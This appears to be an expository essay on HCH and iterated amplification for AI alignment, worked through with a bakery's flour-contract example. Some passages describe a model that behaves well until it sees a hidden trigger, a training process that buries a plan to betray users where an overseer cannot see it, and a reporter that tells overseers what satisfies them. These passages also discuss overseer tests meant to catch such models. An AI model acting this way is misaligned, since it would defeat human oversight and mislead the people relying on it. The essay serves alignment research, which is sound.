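Suppose a flour mill offers a bakery owner a five-year supply contract with 100 clauses, and she asks whether it would be good for her. Clause 12 lets the mill raise its price when its costs rise. Clause 47 counts as a cost anything the mill's parent company charges the mill. Clause 83 makes her pay for a full year's flour if she leaves early. Each clause looks ordinary by itself, but together they let the mill charge almost whatever it likes while she can't afford to leave. H is a careful person who has no legal training and one day to answer each question.

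| Failure | HCH as a definition | HCH as a procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting works but costs too much | The right answers stay the same, but nobody can check a model against them | Training gets no signal, or gets it too expensively to compete |
| HCH has a ceiling | HCH still gives answers, but they are a poor standard for a model that has learned more | Progress stops at the ceiling |
| HCH gives able but harmful answers | A model does harm by matching HCH | An early round may show the fault, if someone recognises it |

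### When splitting is too slow

H can find the trap by checking every group of three clauses. If the model answers in one second and H makes his calls one after another, checking the 4,950 pairs would take under an hour and a half, but checking the 161,700 groups of three would take almost 45 hours. At the end of his day he writes that he has found nothing wrong. The model might have given the same answer without him, so the next model learns nothing new.

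H could make the calls in parallel and pay for more computation instead. Checking every group of three means reading 485,100 clauses, compared with 100 in an ordinary review. If an ordinary review costs one cent, this one costs about $49, and checking every group of four costs about $1,570. For 24,000 training contracts, that comes to about $1.2 million for groups of three and $38 million for groups of four.

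Amplification itself can be inefficient. The finished system's efficiency matters more, compared with that of a less careful developer's system. In their 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky wanted a slowdown closer to twentyfold than to a millionfold, because he didn't believe a careful project could have a millionfold advantage over its rivals. Christiano was stricter and thought even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed". Hubinger later wrote that even a developer in a race could probably accept a system that was less efficient by some constant factor. Ten is a constant factor, so he and Christiano disagree about how much inefficiency is acceptable.

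On the definition reading, it doesn't matter that the check is slow, because the copies are only imagined. If they think to make the check, HCH's answer is that the owner shouldn't sign. But the developers can't carry out the check either, so they can't tell whether their model approximates HCH or only a person who has read the contract for a day.

They do have a partial substitute. In their work on the diamond and the cameras, Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the footage, since whoever planned a trick knows what happened. A lawyer could likewise hide traps in a thousand contracts, and the developers would know the right answers without any search. A model that imitates a hurried reader would fail this test, but one that looked for every trick a lawyer could think of would pass, even if it missed traps that depend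 on something no lawyer knows. If the only trouble is that splitting is slow, this test may be good enough, because the copies in HCH wouldn't know those things either.

The model may also be too weak to match HCH. A commenter who summarised an email discussion with Christiano and others reported that Christiano saw a big problem for training by imitation once H and his helpers can do more than the model can learn. Suppose HCH writes "Don't sign, because of clauses 12, 47 and 83." A model that can't find such traps may learn to write equally confident warnings with the wrong clause numbers. These warnings would closely resemble HCH's answers but be useless. The commenter suggested that H could behave like a teacher, who makes the lessons harder until the pupil stops learning and then eases off. People who run the procedure can do this, because they can change what H writes. On the definition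 reading, HCH's answers are already fixed, so someone would have to define what counts as a good approximation for a weak model.

### When HCH has a ceiling

Now suppose that all 100 clauses are fair, but a model trained on millions of business records has picked up signs that the mill will fail within two years. Nobody could explain why these signs matter. H and his helpers go through the contract and conclude that the owner should sign.

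In 2020, Christiano called knowledge of this kind inaccessible information. Information is accessible, on his definition, if people can get it in one of two ways:

Checking: people can test it, at least once during training, using other information they have access to.

Transfer: the simplest model that gives some accessible information also gives this.

Everything else is inaccessible. The mill's price next month is accessible, because the owner only has to wait. Its price in three years may be accessible by transfer, if a model that predicts one month ahead well also works over longer periods, though Christiano wasn't sure it would. Whether the mill's managers intend to keep their promises is probably inaccessible. A model may represent their intentions in detail because this helps it predict what they will do. But it needs extra machinery to turn that representation into an answer people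 can understand, and it doesn't get this from learning to predict behaviour. If developers also reward plausible answers about intentions, the model may learn to give whatever answers would satisfy them, like the reporter that simulates a human.

One commenter thought even transfer offered little reassurance. If people can't tell whether a model has transferred correctly, they have reason to distrust it either way.

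The procedure can't get past this limit, because H's answers contain only what he and his helpers can work out, so they can't teach the next model to report the signs of failure. Christiano therefore thought it implausible that amplification or debate could solve alignment on their own, and he called inaccessible knowledge an example of the obstructions he had described in 2016. But he didn't think any other approach had made progress on this problem, and he still considered iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy to develop further.

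HCH as a definition still gives answers above the ceiling, which makes the failure harder to notice. Its answer about the contract is "Sign", so a model meant to match HCH should also answer "Sign", even if its internal state contains strong evidence that the mill will fail. The owner would have got better advice from a model that matched HCH less closely and used that evidence.

Christiano thought competition made this a safety problem. He imagined a company that makes every decision by running quick tests on things it can easily measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain and it would lose its customers' goodwill, because the tests measure neither maintainability nor goodwill. People who can ask their AI systems only about accessible facts might be at a similar disadvantage against systems that plan with everything they have learned. Those systems would need some long-term goal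 that developers can specify in accessible terms, such as a number of paperclips. Christiano wrote that "danger just requires anything to be accessible", whereas human flourishing requires one particular quantity to be accessible.

A reviewer doubted that any method could remove this disadvantage. A system that reasons directly about paperclips can use all its information for that purpose, whereas one that imitates amplified people has to work out what a person would conclude. The reviewer thought there might always be a trade-off between safety and performance.

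In 2021, Christiano and colleagues gave a more specific reason why a ceiling might remain. They assumed that amplification and debate would succeed in training honest assistants that help people do science. Even then, gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network to reduce its error, might acquire some knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Suppose the predictor costs $10 million to train and the explaining model costs $500 million. A developer who can spend only a little more than $10 million would then have a powerful predictor but no assistant that can explain it.

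A ceiling of this kind comes from a limited budget, so it affects the procedure more than the definition. Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people could recognise the correct translation of a predictor's internal variables into human terms. They don't expect anyone to have time to do this, but they want to be convinced that a team of people, or an amplification tree, could do it with enough time. This uses the tree as a definition, but the copies in it can examine the predictor, whereas H in the bakery example sees only the contract.

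### Whether the overseer knows what the model knows

Ascription universality, the property behind Zhu's question about Ramanujan, is Christiano's 2019 test for such an overseer. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he compares an overseer A with C, the computation it oversees. People find out what A believes by asking it. C may not answer honestly, or at all, so the test counts every belief that someone could reasonably ascribe to C from its behaviour or workings. For instance, if a chess program sacrifices its queen, someone might ascribe to it the belief that the sacrifice wins.

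Let X be any quantity with a limited range, such as the mill's chance of surviving, and let Φ be any simple fact about what A and C believe. A dominates C if, for every X and every Φ,

E[X | Φ] = E[A's estimate of X | Φ].

Here E is the expectation of whoever applies the test. The equation means that whatever this person learns about the two sets of beliefs, their best estimate is the one they expect A to give. Suppose HCH gives the mill an 80 per cent chance of surviving for five years, while the model's internal state implies 30 per cent. If HCH dominates the model, the owner stays at 80 per cent after hearing both figures, because she expects HCH to have taken account of whatever led to the lower one. If the lower figure lowers her estimate, HCH fails the test.

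An overseer that passes the test should be hard to trick. In Christiano's example, a computation designs a computer with a backdoor for an attacker, and the overseer will know about the backdoor if it would work. The overseer can still be unlucky, since C might act on an assumption that looks silly but turns out to be right. The test also depends on who applies it. If the owner used to work at the mill and knows that the mill pays its debts late, HCH can't pass her test unless H knows this too.

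To pass, HCH has to work out what the model's internal variables mean. It can't ignore methods it doesn't understand, because some of them have a good record. Christiano suggested searching through "bridging" hypotheses, which link the variables to familiar facts. For example, the copies might guess that variable 38 measures how short of cash a company is, then check whether that explains both the model's accurate predictions and what people already know about companies. He hoped this search would not be much harder than the one that produced the model. But he thought none of his practical candidates for an overseer, including HCH with tools for inspecting a neural network, would plausibly pass without an additional mechanism.

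*Nuances with ascription universality* suggests that inspecting the finished model may not be enough. A training process might search for ways to betray its users and leave only the results in the network, as something like a table of responses. Nobody would ascribe a plan to the table, so an overseer could pass the test without knowing about the plan. To prevent this, the overseer would also have to know what the systems that helped create the model knew.

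If HCH is a definition, it has to dominate every model that people want to judge by it. If it is a procedure, H and his current helpers only have to dominate the model they are training, which they can inspect as it learns. This is easier, but they have to do it again in every round. When they no longer can, H may keep producing training answers without knowing what he has missed.

### When HCH gives harmful answers

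HCH may also be very capable and still give the owner bad advice. A gripping argument for signing might spread up the tree by memetic selection, or a brainwashing text might be a second solution to the equation. In either case, the tree would recommend the contract with the trap and explain its advice so well that she signs.

A model that predicts HCH accurately will give her the same advice. Hubinger argued in 2020 for training goals that a model can achieve perfectly only if it is at least trying to do what people want. He thought imitation was a strong candidate because its perfect result is HCH, which people can reason about. They know much less about the perfect result of training a model to win H's approval. But if HCH is harmful, imitation has a known bad result, and each improvement in the model brings it closer to that result.

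Hubinger wasn't very worried about this, because HCH is just a lot of people, who can follow an instruction not to run arbitrary programs. A commenter replied that human society is also just a lot of people, and it often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. Someone else pointed out that anyone can make HCH safe by telling the copies to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Saying that HCH is safe therefore means little without saying how capable it is. Hubinger agreed that this was a good point, and said he meant that an HCH of real people with careful instructions was more likely to be uncompetitive than unsafe.

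Trying to prevent harmful answers can make HCH less capable. For example, H could adopt a rule that no copy may search for the wording that other copies rate highest. This would remove one source of persuasive nonsense, but it might also prevent HCH from drafting a better contract for the bakery.

The procedure gives people a chance to see the fault before the system is very capable. If M(3) already recommends contracts that any lawyer would reject, the developers can stop before they train M(10). But a rare argument that wins only among a billion copies may never appear in the early rounds. And by the time a subtler fault appears, the lawyers may no longer recognise it.

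A model might also behave well in every round and change later. In one of Christiano's examples, a model behaves well until it sees the factors of a certain enormous number. Testers who can't factor the number can't trigger the bad behaviour. He suggests training an adversary that only has to describe the dangerous situation, for example as one in which somebody has factored the number. The adversary would need tools for inspecting the model to find such a description, and an overseer would need them to judge what the model would do in that situation.

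On the definition reading, people can add a safeguard to the definition itself. Christiano proposed a filtered version of HCH that checks the tree's work. The checker looks for the best argument that something has gone wrong, then decides whether to withhold the answer. It does this three times, and the majority decides. Suppose a tree goes wrong once in a million questions, and a checker with ten times the budget goes wrong once in 100,000. If the three checks fail independently, the chance that at least two go wrong is about

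3 × (1/100,000)² = 3 in ten billion.

Voting works better here than for open questions because each check ends in a yes or a no, but it still fails if all three checks contain the same mistake.

### Keeping people in control

In 2016, Christiano suggested that a model might do well enough without knowing much about human values. A model that can interact with a person for only a day may be unable to learn what they value, however intelligent it is. But it could still learn that people want to avoid terrible outcomes, stay in control of the systems they build, and keep those systems from falling behind competitors. It could act on this until it had time to learn more.

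Such a model could advise the bakery owner without knowing how she weighs profit against time with her family. It might find her a contract that she can cancel at three months' notice, even if the flour costs 8 per cent more. On $100,000 of flour a year, she would pay an extra $8,000 to keep her options open. Both readings are easier to satisfy in this case, because HCH only has to be right about whether she keeps control, and H only has to split up that narrower question.

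A commenter compared the idea to Yudkowsky's stories about genies, arguing that a model that doesn't understand what people consider terrible might bring it about, and that formal control might come too late because computers think faster than people. Christiano had already accepted part of this objection. He wrote that in the worst case the model would have to be especially cautious or risk doing terrible things in the short term, but he didn't think this would be catastrophic.

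His later work on inaccessible information raises a more serious problem. To keep the owner in control, a model has to judge how good her position is. Her right to cancel is worth little if every other mill in the region is about to close. When asked in 2020, Christiano agreed that this difficulty also affected his plan to have AI systems secure flexible influence for people and leave the harder questions until later. Whether people are in a good position depends on which technologies will matter and whether anyone is manipulating them, and these facts may be inaccessible too. The fallback therefore doesn't help with missing knowledge of how to act effectively, which he had called the worst case in 2016.

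### Amplification without splitting

If splitting fails, developers can still amplify a model in other ways, such as letting it think for longer. A reader who keeps all 100 clauses in mind may notice the trap without checking 161,700 groups, so longer thinking could repair the procedure where splitting is too slow. But it stops helping once the model settles on an answer, as in Yudkowsky's example of the Go network. And if H doesn't take part, developers need other evidence that he would accept the model's conclusion after more thought.

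Hints leave the final decision with H or with a copy of the model. In Christiano's simplest scheme for amplification, one copy thinks about a question and writes a hint, and another copy reads the hint and answers. Together they have twice as long to think, and the hint only has to be better than nothing. For the bakery contract, the hint might be "Check what counts as a cost before you read clause 12." The second copy still reads the whole contract, so the method doesn't lose any connections between clauses. But a hint can only point to something the first copy has noticed, and a persuasive hint can mislead.

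Tools can raise HCH's ceiling by supplying new information, which rereading the contract can't do. In Christiano's most general scheme, the copies share a large memory and can run programs on it. A program could work out what the owner would pay under 10,000 possible histories of grain prices, and a search tool could fetch the mill's accounts. On the definition reading, though, someone would have to specify what the accounts contain, as with the imagined copies' laboratory experiments. If H relies on a program that nobody understands, he again risks giving capable but harmful answers.

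Christiano and colleagues discuss a more ambitious method called imitative generalization, which searches for the change in people's understanding of the world that lets them make the best predictions. The result would be something like a handbook for H. Developers could try many handbooks and keep the one that helps H, or an imitation of him, predict most accurately how 10,000 past supply contracts turned out. Because they choose the handbook by testing it against past results, H is no longer limited to what he could work out by reflection. If the handbook describes the signs that a mill is about to fail, H can use them even though no copy of H would have discovered them.

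The best handbook may not use any ideas that H recognises. It might predict every payment correctly using hundreds of pages of calculations in which nothing corresponds to a mill, a debt or a promise. H could follow all of it and still be unable to say whether the contract serves the owner. He would need to translate the calculations into ideas he recognises, which is the same problem as finding out what the predictor has learned about the diamond.

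Christiano and colleagues nevertheless hoped to combine these methods. In their rough plan, amplification and imitative generalization would find instructions that make people as capable as an AI trained without safeguards, and a solution to the translation problem would make those instructions intelligible. Someone would also specify how to score the futures the system predicts, along the lines of Christiano's 2012 proposal. The plan would still use amplification in training, but would also need an idealised process to define which futures are good.
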